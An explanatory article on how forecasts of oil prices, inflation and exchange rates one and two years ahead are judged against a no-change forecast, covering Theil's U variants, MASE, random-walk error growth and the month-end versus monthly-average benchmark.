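# Forecasting oil prices, inflation and exchange rates one and two years ahead: how often models beat a no-change forecast

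## The three variables, the two horizons and the no-change forecast

Economists who forecast oil prices, consumer price inflation or exchange rates usually compare their models with a no-change forecast, which takes the latest value of a series as the forecast for every later date. If a barrel of oil costs $80 today, the no-change forecast is $80 for next year and for the year after. The comparison became standard in exchange-rate research after 1983, when Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that the leading models of the 1970s did no better than a no-change forecast. Oil and inflation forecasters later adopted the comparison too.

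Central banks need forecasts for one and two years ahead because a change in interest rates takes about that long to work through to prices. The European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund both use oil price forecasts in their wider projections (Alquist and Kilian, 2008, *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?*). Budget offices use such forecasts to project tax revenue and index-linked spending, and energy agencies such as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publish their own.

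### The price of oil

Traders price most grades of crude oil by reference to a few "marker" crudes, and two of these dominate the forecasting literature. West Texas Intermediate (WTI) comes from Texas and southern Oklahoma and trades at Cushing, Oklahoma. Brent is a blend from the North Sea. EIA calls it the most widely used global benchmark, although Brent loadings were only about 1 percent of world crude production in 2013. Forecasters mostly work with the spot price of each, which EIA's *Definitions, Sources and Explanatory Notes* define as the price of a one-time purchase for immediate delivery at a specific place.

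A third series, the US refiners' acquisition cost, comes from a monthly survey of what refiners pay for crude, including transport and other fees. EIA's *Definitions, Sources and Explanatory Notes* lists separate figures for domestic oil, imported oil and a composite of the two.

The choice of oil price series limits which years a study can use. Before 1973 the WTI price stayed the same for long periods and then jumped, because the Texas Railroad Commission and other state regulators set how much oil each well could produce. Some regulation lasted until the mid-1980s. *Forecasting the Price of Oil* (Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson, 2011) therefore treats the refiners' cost of imported oil as the better guide to the world market, but that series begins in 1974. Monthly Brent prices begin in 1987. *What Central Bankers Need to Know about Forecasting Oil Prices* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2012) extends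 the Brent series back to 1973 by assuming that it moved in step with the refiners' cost.

Each of these prices has a nominal and a real version. The nominal price is in dollars per barrel. The real price is the nominal price divided by a consumer price index, so it measures the price of oil relative to other goods. If oil and everything else double in price, the nominal price doubles and the real price stays the same.

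### Consumer price inflation

A consumer price index (CPI) tracks the cost of a typical household's purchases. Year-on-year inflation compares the index in one month, P(t), with the index twelve months earlier:

π(t) = 100 × [P(t) / P(t−12) − 1]

At a 12-month horizon, the no-change forecast for inflation is that prices will rise by the same percentage over the coming year as over the past year, and the two years do not overlap.

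Two studies that report results for inflation 24 months ahead may have forecast different things. The term can mean the year-on-year rate in that month, which covers only the second of the two years, or average annual inflation over both years, 100 × [(P(t+24) / P(t))^(1/2) − 1]. Suppose inflation is now 2 percent, and prices then rise by 6 percent in the first year and 2 percent in the second. On the first definition, the no-change forecast of 2 percent is exactly right. On the second, actual inflation is 4.0 percent a year, so the same forecast is 2 percentage points too low.

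### Exchange rates

A nominal exchange rate is the price of one currency in another, such as dollars per euro. A nominal effective exchange rate averages a currency's rates against many others, weighted by trade. The real effective exchange rate (REER) also adjusts for relative prices. The most common source of these indices is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Its *Exchange rate statistics* (2018) cover 61 economies, with weights based on trade in manufactures and price adjustments based on consumer prices. A rise in the index means the currency has appreciated.

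Adjusting an exchange rate for relative prices can greatly change the accuracy of a no-change forecast. Between 2014 and 2017 the nominal index for the Argentine peso fell 41 percent, from 53.2 to 31.4. The real index barely moved, from 73.9 to 74.3, because Argentine prices rose much faster than those of the country's trading partners. A no-change forecast made in 2014 would have been far off for the nominal index and almost exactly right for the real one.

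### How forecasters test a model

A forecast's origin is the date on which it is made, using only data up to that date. Its horizon is the time between the origin and the date being forecast. A model that fits past data closely may still forecast poorly, because its coefficients may reflect chance events in those years. Researchers therefore run out-of-sample tests. They estimate the model on early data, forecast dates not used in the estimation, then move the origin forward and repeat.

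The estimation window can be rolling or expanding. A rolling window keeps its length, dropping the oldest month as it adds a new one. *Real exchange rate forecasting* (Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek, 2012) used 15-year windows for the REERs of nine currencies. The first ran from January 1975 to December 1989, the second began and ended a month later, and so on until early 2012. This produced 256 forecasts at 12 months and 244 at 24. An expanding window keeps its first month and grows. Alquist and Kilian used one for several of their oil models, beginning with data from April 1983 to December 1990. Keeping the older data makes the estimated coefficients more precise, but those years may no longer resemble the present. Tashman, reviewing the design of out-of-sample tests, complained that researchers had never formally analysed such choices, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare.

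A fair test also needs real-time data, the figures available at the forecast origin. Statistical offices publish the CPI about a month late, and they revise many other series for years. Baumeister and Kilian used an archive with one "vintage" of the data for each month from January 1991 to December 2011, and filled the gap at the end of each CPI series by assuming that inflation equaled its past average. Revisions matter less for spot oil prices and nominal exchange rates, which are final when they appear, and for consumer prices, where revisions are rare and small. They matter more for the refiners' acquisition cost, which EIA first publishes as an estimate and later corrects.

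To score the forecasts, researchers most often use the root mean squared error (RMSE). They square each error, average the squares over all N forecasts and take the square root:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (actual − forecast)² ]

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 10 percent adds as much to the sum as a hundred errors of 1 percent.

### The random walk

The case for the no-change forecast rests on a model called the random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step:

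y(t) = y(t−1) + ε(t)

The steps ε are independent of one another, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After h months the series stands at y(t) plus the sum of h steps. If a forecaster announces some number f at date t, the expected squared error is

(y(t) − f)² + hσ²

No forecast can reduce the second term, because it comes from steps that have not yet happened. The first term is zero only if f equals y(t), so the latest value is the best possible forecast at every horizon.

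A random walk with drift adds a constant α to each step, and its best forecast h steps ahead is y(t) + hα. However, α is hard to estimate. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of teaching notes from Duke University, uses 4,006 daily values of the dollar–euro rate from 1999 to 2014. The average daily change was a tenth of its standard error, so it was indistinguishable from zero. For oil, Alquist and Kilian tried several drift terms on the nominal WTI price from January 1991 to February 2007. At 12 months, the drift estimated on an expanding window gave an RMSE 0.99 times that of the plain no-change forecast (the square root of the ratio of squared errors they report), a statistically insignificant gain. Extrapolating the latest month's change did worse than the no-change forecast, with a ratio of 1.04. They did not test 24 months.

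The evidence supports a random walk fairly well for oil prices. Hamilton (2008), in *Understanding Crude Oil Prices*, examined the real price from 1970 to early 2008 and found that past oil price changes, US interest rates and US economic growth all failed to help predict the next quarter's change. He also tested whether the level of the price helps to predict its next move, as it would if high prices tended to fall back. The test statistic was +0.69, and only a value below −1.95 would have counted against a random walk.

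Hamilton also gives an economic reason. If people expected oil to be much more expensive next year, they could buy it now, store it and sell it later. Their purchases would raise today's price until the expected gain no longer exceeded the cost of storage and interest. The argument is weaker for expected price falls, because refiners need some stocks whatever the outlook, but Hamilton doubts that this need could account for price changes with a standard deviation of 15 percent a quarter. Most large changes should therefore be unexpected. Speculators limit expected changes in exchange rates in a similar way. The argument doesn't apply directly to inflation, because traders can't buy and store a rate of change.

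A series may not follow a random walk even if a test fails to reject that hypothesis. Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek point out that such tests have little power when a series returns to its average very slowly. But the no-change forecast can do well even when the series does not follow a random walk. Alquist and Kilian explain that a richer model's coefficients must be estimated from limited data, and the estimation errors can reduce accuracy more than the extra information improves it.

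### Why errors grow with the square root of the horizon

In the same model, the no-change forecast's error over h months is the sum of h independent monthly steps. Variances of independent steps add up, so the error has variance hσ² and standard deviation σ√h. The standard deviation at 12 months is √12, or about 3.5, times the one-month value, and at 24 months it is √24, or about 4.9, times that value. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by √2, or about 1.41.

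If monthly changes in the oil price have a standard deviation of 9 percent, the no-change forecast has an RMSE of about 31 percent at 12 months and 44 percent at 24. For a stable REER whose monthly changes have a standard deviation of 1.3 percent, the RMSEs are about 4.5 and 6.4 percent. The table compares these illustrations with estimates from data. The REER estimates are square roots of the squared errors that Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek report for 1990 to 2012. The real oil price estimates come from applying the square-root rule to Hamilton's quarterly standard deviation of 15.28 percent.

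| Series | RMSE of no-change forecast, 12 months | RMSE of no-change forecast, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, illustration (9% a month) | 31% | 44% |
| Real oil price, Hamilton | 31% | 43% |
| Calm REER, illustration (1.3% a month) | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Swiss franc REER, Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| US dollar REER, Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| Mexican peso REER, Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek | 10.5% | 16.5% |

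Hamilton started from an oil price of $115 a barrel in early 2008 and calculated that a price anywhere from $34 to $391 four years later would be unsurprising. The same calculation gives a range of $62 to $212 after one year and $48 to $273 after two.

The rule fits the data fairly well. Across the nine currencies in Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek, the 24-month error was between 1.30 and 1.57 times the 12-month error, averaging 1.42. For WTI, the RMSE in Alquist and Kilian's sample rose from $2.65 at one month to $8.12 at 12 months, less than the $9.16 that the rule implies. Neither result establishes whether the series are random walks. If a REER closed half of any gap from its long-run average in five years, its 24-month error would still be 1.37 times its 12-month error, too close to the rule's 1.41 to distinguish with a couple of decades of data.

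An RMSE alone is a poor measure of a model's quality because the errors differ so much in size. An RMSE of 25 percent would be good for the oil price a year ahead, but one of 6 percent for the Swiss franc's REER would be worse than assuming no change. Inflation errors are also in percentage points, while some oil studies report errors in dollars. Forecasters therefore divide a model's RMSE by that of the no-change forecast for the same series, dates and horizon. This ratio is called Theil's U.

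## Theil's U and the other accuracy ratios

Two different statistics are called Theil's U, and both come from the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil. From 1952 to 1955 Theil worked at the Central Planning Bureau in The Hague, which prepared yearly forecasts of the Dutch economy. Theil (1990) recalled in *Econometric Research in the Early 1950s* that his task was to build a new econometric model of the Netherlands, and that he decided to study the accuracy of forecasts as well. That work became *Economic Forecasts and Policy* (1958, second edition 1961). When more forecast data became available, he wrote a new book, *Applied Economic Forecasting* (1966), instead of a third edition.

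Theil used the letter U for two different coefficients. The one in his 1958 book always lies between 0 and 1. The one in his 1966 book compares a forecast with the assumption of no change and has no upper limit. Later writers call them U1 and U2, but some textbooks give only one. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil’s Inequality Coefficients* cites a 1997 textbook by Pindyck and Rubinfeld, which has only U1, and a 1998 textbook by Makridakis and colleagues, which has only U2. Someone who learned from either book could easily misread a table headed "Theil's U".

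### The formulas

Let Y(t) be the latest value at the forecast origin, F(t+h) the forecast for h months later, and Y(t+h) the outcome. The sums run over all N forecast origins. U1 is the RMSE divided by the typical size of the forecasts plus the typical size of the outcomes:

U1 = √[ (1/N) Σ (F(t+h) − Y(t+h))² ] / ( √[ (1/N) Σ F(t+h)² ] + √[ (1/N) Σ Y(t+h)² ] )

Perfect forecasts give 0. The starting value Y(t) appears nowhere in the formula, so U1 involves no comparison with a no-change forecast.

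U2 does involve one. Theil worked with relative changes, so he divided every error by the starting value:

U2 = √{ Σ [ (F(t+h) − Y(t+h)) / Y(t) ]² / Σ [ (Y(t+h) − Y(t)) / Y(t) ]² }

If the forecast is always Y(t), the numerator and denominator are equal and U2 is 1. Values below 1 mean the model was more accurate than the no-change forecast.

Most economists now leave out the division by Y(t) and take the plain ratio of the two RMSEs:

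Theil's U = √{ Σ (F(t+h) − Y(t+h))² / Σ (Y(t+h) − Y(t))² }

*Exchange Rate Predictability in a Changing World* (Byrne, Korobilis and Ribeiro, 2014), for example, computes Theil's U from RMSEs in this way, with a random walk without drift as the benchmark. U is the same whether a model forecasts the level of a series or its change, provided the forecaster knows the starting value exactly. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) showed in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* that the starting value then cancels out of the forecast error.

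U2 and the RMSE ratio can differ widely for a series whose level changes a lot, such as the oil price. Suppose a model makes two forecasts. In the first, oil costs $20, the model predicts $28 and the outcome is $30. In the second, oil costs $100, the model predicts $125 and the outcome is $110. The model's errors are $2 and $15, and the no-change forecast is $10 off both times. The RMSE ratio is 1.07, so the model does slightly worse than the no-change forecast. U2 is 0.35, because a $10 rise from $20 counts as a 50 percent change and dominates the sum. Exchange-rate studies usually take logarithms first, which turns errors into approximate percentages and brings the RMSE ratio close to U2. This doesn't work for inflation rates, which can be zero or negative, and in U2 an error divided by a rate of 0.1 percent would outweigh all the others.

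### Why a tiny U1 can accompany a loss

Suppose that the latest value of a REER is 100. A model forecasts 105 for next year, and the outcome is 102. The model's error is 3 points and the no-change forecast's error is 2, so:

- U1 = 3 / (105 + 102) = 0.014
- Theil's U = 3 / 2 = 1.5

On a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 is perfect, 0.014 looks excellent. But the model has lost, with an error half as large again as the error from assuming no change. (U2 is also 1.5 here, because there is only one starting value.)

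U1 is small because the index is near 100 and moves by only a few points a year. When forecasts and outcomes are both close to some level L, the denominator is about 2L, so U1 is roughly half the percentage error. This lowers the no-change forecast's U1 just as much. With the 12-month errors that Ca' Zorzi and Rubaszek found, its U1 would be about 0.025 for the Swiss franc's REER and 0.05 for the Mexican peso's. Even for oil, with an error of about 31 percent, it would be only about 0.15.

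Before U2 appeared in the textbooks, Zarnowitz (1967) warned in *Summary Measures and Types of Error* against measuring errors relative to the level of a series. His example was US gross national product. Business forecasters missed its level by about 2 percent on average between 1953 and 1963, which would put U1 near 0.01, but their average error was almost half the error from assuming that next year's figure would equal this year's.

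U1 also depends on whether the same forecast is expressed as a level or a rate of change. Suppose the consumer price index is 300, a model forecasts inflation of 2 percent and prices rise by 4 percent. For the index, the forecast is 306 and the outcome is 312, so U1 is 0.01. For the inflation rate, the forecast is 2 and the outcome is 4, so U1 is 0.33.

Theil compared predicted with actual percentage changes, which removes the effect of the level. On that basis the REER forecast above has a U1 of 3 / (5 + 2) = 0.43, and the no-change forecast has a U1 of exactly 1 because all its predicted changes are zero. The model therefore scores far better than the no-change forecast, even though it is less accurate. Any single forecast with the right sign gets a U1 below 1 on changes, even if it predicts a rise of 50 percent and the actual rise is 2 percent.

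For series that fluctuate around zero, U1 can rank two sets of forecasts in the wrong order. The Economics Network gives an example in which the outcome alternates between −1 and 1. One set of forecasts is zero in every period but the last. The other is always three times the outcome, so its errors are larger in every period. U1 is 0.96 for the better forecasts and 0.50 for the worse ones. U2 ranks them correctly, at about 0.5 and 1.

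A study that reports only U1 may still be usable if it gives U1 for both the model and a no-change forecast on the same dates. When the level is large relative to the changes, the two denominators are nearly equal, so dividing the model's U1 by the no-change U1 gives approximately the RMSE ratio. In the REER example, the no-change forecast has a U1 of 2 / (100 + 102) = 0.0099, and dividing 0.0145 by this gives 1.46, close to the true ratio of 1.5. The size of the numbers also helps to identify the statistic. If 0.014 were an RMSE ratio for the Swiss franc's REER at 12 months, the model's typical error would be 0.07 percent, which nobody achieves a year ahead. *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks* (Sengupta, Singh and Chakraborty, 2025) reports U1, and the same check applies to it.

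### Squared errors and out-of-sample R-squared

Many studies, including Alquist and Kilian's on oil, report the ratio of mean squared errors without taking the root. Confusingly, some authors call this Theil's U as well. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, define U as a ratio of squared errors, so a model whose RMSE is 0.90 times that of the no-change forecast has a U of 0.81 in their notation. The conversion is simple:

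Theil's U = √(squared-error ratio)

Out-of-sample R-squared is the share of the no-change forecast's squared error that the model removes:

R² (out-of-sample) = 1 − squared-error ratio = 1 − U²

A 25 percent cut in squared error relative to the no-change forecast gives an R-squared of 0.25 and a U of √0.75, or about 0.87. A negative R-squared means that the model had a larger squared error than the no-change forecast.

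| Theil's U | Squared-error ratio | Out-of-sample R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| 1.50 | 2.25 | −1.25 |

When U is close to 1, the percentage gain in squared error is about twice the gain in RMSE, so the same result looks more impressive in squared form. Squaring U gives the ratio of mean squared errors exactly for a single series but only approximately for an average over several. If a model has a U of 0.6 for one currency and 1.2 for another, the average U is 0.90. The squared ratios, 0.36 and 1.44, also average 0.90, but the square root of that is 0.95.

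*Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making* (Theil, 1960) used a measure very like the out-of-sample R-squared. Theil assumed that a policy-maker's loss grows with the square of the forecast error and set the loss from a no-change forecast at 1. He called a forecast's loss on this scale its "failure", and 1 minus the failure its "success". With a single variable, failure is the squared-error ratio and success is the out-of-sample R-squared. The Dutch planning forecasts captured about 70 percent of the size of actual changes. If every forecast had captured exactly 70 percent, their failure would have been 0.3², or 0.09, and their U would have been 0.30. He noted that real forecasts would do worse, because their errors are less regular. He also showed that success can be negative when most changes are random and the forecaster cannot predict the random part. In that case the policy-maker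 should ignore the forecast and assume no change.

A published R-squared can be converted into Theil's U only if its benchmark is the no-change forecast, and studies of stock returns usually use the average of past returns instead. This R-squared also differs from the ordinary one, the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is a poor measure of accuracy when a series has a trend. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined one set of business forecasts of US consumer spending, made a year ahead for 1953 to 1963. The squared correlation with actual spending was 0.995, but the RMSE was 1.69 times that of a simple extrapolation from past spending (the square root of the 2.86 they report), mainly because the forecasts were too low by $8.8 billion on average.

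### MASE

Machine-learning studies often report the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler introduced in 2006. It uses absolute errors instead of squared ones:

MASE = average of |F(t+h) − Y(t+h)| over the test dates / average of |Y(i) − Y(i−m)| over the estimation data

The denominator is the average error of a naive forecast m months ahead. Researchers usually set m to 1, or to 12 for monthly data with a seasonal pattern. Unlike the denominator of Theil's U, it comes from the data used to estimate the model, and m may be much shorter than the forecast horizon.

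The mismatch is severe at 24 months. If a series is a random walk with normally distributed steps, the average absolute error grows with the square root of the horizon, just as the RMSE does. The no-change forecast itself would then have these MASE values:

| Forecast | Denominator uses 1-month changes | Denominator uses 12-month changes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months ahead | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 24 months ahead | 4.9 | 1.4 |
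| Average over months 1 to 24 | 3.4 | 0.97 |

So a model with a MASE of 3.9 at 24 months, on the 1-month scale, has beaten the no-change forecast, because its average error is 0.80 times that of the no-change forecast. A MASE above 1 shows only that the model's average error is larger than that of naive forecasts over the shorter step in the earlier period. A model can also have a MASE below 1 and still lose to the no-change forecast. If the series is half as volatile in the test period as in the estimation data, the no-change forecast's MASE at 24 months on the 12-month scale falls to 0.7, so a model that scores 0.9 has done worse.

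A model's MASE can be converted to an approximate Theil's U by dividing it by the no-change forecast's MASE at the same horizon and on the same dates. The denominators cancel, leaving a ratio of average absolute errors, which equals Theil's U exactly if both sets of errors are normally distributed around zero. Without a MASE for the no-change forecast, the conversion is impossible.

### What Theil's U leaves out

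For a single date, a model beats the no-change forecast only if it predicts the right direction and less than twice the actual change. In the REER example the index rose from 100 to 102, so any forecast between 100 and 104 would have beaten no change. The forecast of 105 did not, although it had the right direction. It was still useful for someone who only needs to know whether a currency will rise or fall, such as an exporter deciding when to convert its earnings.

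The success ratio measures this kind of accuracy. It is the share of forecasts in which the predicted change has the same sign as the actual change:

Success ratio = (number of forecasts with the correct direction) / N

A no-change forecast predicts no direction, so a model's success ratio, the share of its forecasts with the correct sign, is usually compared with the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. That benchmark is too easy to beat when a series mostly moves one way. Of the 134 Dutch forecasts in Theil's 1960 essay, 88 percent had the correct sign, but most of the variables were rising strongly, and repeating the previous year's change gave the correct sign 80 percent of the time. Diebold and Lopez recommend comparing the forecasts with a coin weighted by how often each direction occurs. If a currency rises in 70 percent of cases and a model predicts a rise in 90 percent, chance alone gives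 a success ratio of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. A later section on statistical significance covers whether a higher ratio could be luck.

Theil's U also does not measure the absolute size of the errors. If the no-change forecast for oil has a typical error of 44 percent at 24 months, a U of 0.90 means a typical error of about 40 percent, which is still larger than the no-change forecast's 31 percent error at 12 months. If a model with the same central forecast reduced the standard deviation by a tenth, Hamilton's one-year range of likely prices, $62 to $212 a barrel, would narrow only to $66 to $199. A budget office that must plan for low prices would gain little from this, and it could not work out the range from the ratio alone.

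Because the errors are squared, a single episode can decide the result. Suppose that over 20 dates the no-change forecast is wrong by 5 percent 19 times and by 60 percent once, when the price collapses. A model is wrong by 6 percent 19 times and by 40 percent in the collapse. Its U is 0.75, although it was less accurate than the no-change forecast on 19 of the 20 dates, and the ratio of average absolute errors is 0.99. Theil also counted how many of a group of 44 early Dutch forecasts came closer to the outcome than the no-change forecast did, and about 80 percent had.

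U also does not distinguish a consistent error, which a forecaster might correct, from a random one. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. In the consumer spending forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz examined, the squared average error made up 76 percent of the mean squared error. When they corrected both the forecasts and the rival extrapolations for systematic errors, the RMSE ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.61 (again, square roots of their figures). They made the correction with hindsight, though, and a forecaster in 1953 could not have known how large the errors would be.

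A low U may also reflect a weak benchmark more than a good model. Suppose a series varies randomly around a fixed average, with each value independent of the last and a standard deviation of σ. The best forecast is always the average, with an RMSE of σ. The no-change forecast uses the latest value, which contains its own random deviation, so its RMSE is σ√2. U is therefore 0.71, even though the forecaster knows only the long-run average. Conversely, Diebold and Lopez warn that a U near 1 isn't necessarily bad, because the random walk is hard to beat for many economic and financial series.

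## Choosing the right no-change forecast

A no-change forecast can start from more than one value. Suppose oil climbs steadily from $70 to $80 a barrel during March and averages $75. At the end of the month, a forecaster can carry forward either the March average or the last trading day's price of $80. The two forecasts have different errors, so a model's Theil's U depends on which one is in the denominator.

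Most studies of the real oil price have used the latest monthly average as the no-change forecast, because the EIA, the World Bank and the IMF publish monthly prices as averages. Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, argued that the benchmark should be the last daily price. The same problem affects forecasts of average exchange rates. McCarthy and Snudden (2025), in *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, found 19 studies that forecast monthly, quarterly or annual averages of effective exchange rates and 18 that did so for bilateral rates, all of which used the latest average as the benchmark. The much larger literature on exchange rates at the end of a month or on a particular day avoids the problem, because its no-change forecasts also start from a single day's rate.

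### Why the last price beats the average

Suppose the daily price follows a random walk and the forecaster wants to predict the average price in a future month. Time is measured in months, and σ² is the variance of the price change over one month, spread evenly over many small independent steps. P is the price at the end of the latest month, A(0) is that month's average, and A(h) is the average for the month being forecast, h months later.

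The gap between a month's average price and its opening price has variance σ²/3, where σ² is the variance of the price change over the full month. A price change that comes a fraction u of the way through the month affects only the remaining 1 − u of that month's prices, so it moves the average by 1 − u times its size. Its contribution to the variance is therefore multiplied by (1 − u)², which averages 1/3 over the month.

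The gap between a month's average and its closing price has the same variance. This is because a price change that occurs a fraction u of the way through the month is missing from the fraction u of prices that came before it, and the mean of u² is also 1/3.

The error of the end-of-month forecast has two independent parts. The price moves from P to the opening price of the target month, which takes h − 1 months and has variance (h − 1)σ². The target month's average then differs from that opening price with variance σ²/3. The mean squared error is therefore:

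E[A(h) − P]² = (h − 1)σ² + σ²/3 = (h − 2/3)σ²

A forecaster who carries forward the monthly average makes the same error plus the gap between P and A(0), which depends only on price changes before the forecast origin:

E[A(h) − A(0)]² = (h − 2/3)σ² + σ²/3 = (h − 1/3)σ²

The ratio of the end-of-month figure to the monthly-average figure is (3h − 2)/(3h − 1), which is 0.5 at one month, 0.971 at 12 months and 0.986 at 24. The monthly average's extra error is σ²/3 at every horizon, so it matters less as the total error grows. Benmoussa and colleagues calculated the ratio using 21 separate trading days a month and obtained 0.54, 0.97 and 0.99.

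### How large a false gain can be

A model with no forecasting skill can therefore beat the monthly average. If it merely repeats the latest daily price, its U is the square root of the ratios above: 0.71 at one month, 0.986 at 12 months and 0.993 at 24. Dividing a published U by these figures gives its approximate value against the end-of-month price. A U of 0.80 at one month becomes 1.13, which means the model does worse than the end-of-month price. A U of 0.85 at 12 months becomes 0.86, and a U of 0.90 at 24 months becomes 0.91. The choice of starting value can account for a large gain at one month, but for a gain of only about 1 percent at one or two years.

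A model that uses only monthly averages can also show a false gain, though a smaller one. The statistician Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk makes its changes predictable. A price rise in the middle of March lifts the March average by about half its size and the April average by the rest, so a rise in one month's average tends to be followed by a rise in the next. With many trading days in a month, the correlation between one monthly change and the next is about 0.25. The best forecast from past averages alone would have a U of 0.97 at one month and 0.998 at 12. Benmoussa and colleagues fitted a simple time-series model that can capture this carry-over, and its U for WTI at one month was 0.96 (the square root of 0.92).

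The success ratio is the more distorted measure at long horizons. McCarthy and Snudden simulated 5,000 random walks, each with 30 years of daily data, and checked how often the end-of-month price lay on the same side of the latest monthly average as the eventual outcome. It did so 74 percent of the time one month ahead, 55 percent at 12 months and 54 percent at 24. A study that measures direction from the latest average can therefore report a success ratio of 0.55 a year ahead even when price changes are unpredictable.

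### The two starting values in real data

Benmoussa and colleagues tested the idea on the real price of oil from January 1992 to December 2018. At the end of each month, they used real-time data to forecast the monthly average price 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. They took daily WTI and Brent prices from the EIA and deflated the averages and the closing prices by the same consumer price index. The refiners' acquisition cost has no daily series, so they estimated its month-end value from movements in WTI.

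The table gives Theil's U for the no-change forecast based on the end-of-month price, with the one based on the monthly average as the benchmark. The oil figures are square roots of the squared-error ratios that Benmoussa and colleagues report. The exchange-rate figures are McCarthy and Snudden's median RMSE ratios for the nominal dollar exchange rates and REERs of 83 countries, with forecasts made from 2004 to 2022.

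| Series | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, in theory | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| WTI, real | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Brent, real | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Refiners' cost of imports, real | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Nominal exchange rates, median | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| REERs, median | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

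Oil prices and nominal exchange rates follow the theory closely. Benmoussa and colleagues found that the variance of the real WTI price was almost the same for averages (144.1) as for closing prices (146.5), so averaging brought no useful smoothing and only made the information older. For WTI, the gain from using the closing price was still statistically significant at 12 months, but not at 24. For REERs, the choice between averages and closing values hardly matters, even one month ahead.

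McCarthy and Snudden also showed how many false discoveries the weak benchmark can produce. They forecast monthly averages of nominal exchange rates one month ahead with a regression on the latest daily rate. These forecasts were significantly more accurate than the latest monthly average in 80 percent of countries, but significantly more accurate than the end-of-month rate in 4 percent, about what chance would produce. Later work on oil has re-tested older models in the same way, and the section on oil prices gives the results at 12 and 24 months.

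The distortion is larger for quarterly and annual averages, because h then counts quarters or years. For quarterly averages of a random walk, the false U is 0.95 four quarters ahead and 0.98 eight quarters ahead. Benmoussa and colleagues' corresponding results for WTI are 0.98 and 1.01. For annual averages, the theoretical figures are 0.71 one year ahead and 0.89 two years ahead. A budget office that forecasts next year's average oil price in late December could therefore seem to cut the error by 29 percent, compared with assuming that this year's average will persist, just by using the latest price as its forecast. Even one year ahead, a low U for annual averages is weak evidence of forecasting skill if the benchmark is last year's average.

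### Adding a drift

A random walk with drift beats the plain no-change forecast only if the forecaster can estimate the drift precisely enough. Suppose the true drift is α a month and the forecaster estimates it as the average change over the past N months. That estimate has variance σ²/N, and the error accumulates over h months, so the two mean squared errors are:

No change: hσ² + h²α²

Estimated drift: hσ² + h²σ²/N

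At any horizon, adding an estimated drift improves the forecast only if the true drift α is larger than σ/√N in absolute value. With 20 years of monthly data and an oil price whose monthly changes have a standard deviation of 9 percent, the true drift would have to exceed 0.58 percent a month, or about 7 percent a year. For a REER with a standard deviation of 1.3 percent, the threshold is about 1 percent a year. If the true drift is zero, estimating it from 20 years of data gives a U of 1.02 at 12 months and 1.05 at 24.

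These numbers help explain why Rossi's (2013) survey, *Exchange Rate Predictability*, concluded that the random walk without drift was the hardest benchmark to beat. Moosa and Burns (2016), in *The random walk as a forecasting benchmark*, replied that no theory guarantees this and that the answer depends on the data. In their results, the version without drift could have the lower RMSE, but the version with drift predicted direction better and was more profitable. The result on direction follows partly from the definition, since a forecast of no change never predicts a direction.

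Drift matters most for the nominal exchange rates of countries with high inflation. For a currency like the Argentine peso, a model can get a low U just by predicting that it will keep falling. Studies that pool these currencies with the euro and the yen may therefore report an average that overstates the models' skill.

A forecaster can avoid much of the estimation error by taking the drift from another source. Alquist and colleagues raised the current nominal oil price by the inflation rate that survey respondents expected. This beat the no-change forecast by a wide margin at horizons of several years, but not at intermediate ones, probably because the adjustment is small there relative to the typical error. If expected inflation is 2.5 percent a year, the forecast rises by 5 percent over 24 months, while the typical error of the no-change forecast is about 44 percent. Even if the extra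 5 percent were exactly right on average, U would fall only to 0.994.

### Forecasting the long-run average

The historical mean is a naive forecast of the opposite kind, because it ignores the latest value altogether. Its accuracy depends on how fast a series returns to its average. Suppose that a series has variance V around a fixed average and that a share ρ^h of any gap remains after h months. The historical mean then has a mean squared error of V, and the no-change forecast has one of 2V(1 − ρ^h), so:

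U of the historical mean = 1 / √[2(1 − ρ^h)]

The historical mean has a U below 1, and so beats the no-change forecast, only if ρ^h is below one half. This happens only at horizons longer than the half-life, the time it takes for half of a gap from the mean to close. A forecaster who knows the speed of return can do better than either by predicting that the gap will shrink to ρ^h of its present size. That forecast has a U of √[(1 + ρ^h)/2].

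| Half-life | Historical mean, 12 months | Historical mean, 24 months | Gradual return, 12 months | Gradual return, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 3 years | 1.56 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 5 years | 1.97 | 1.44 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

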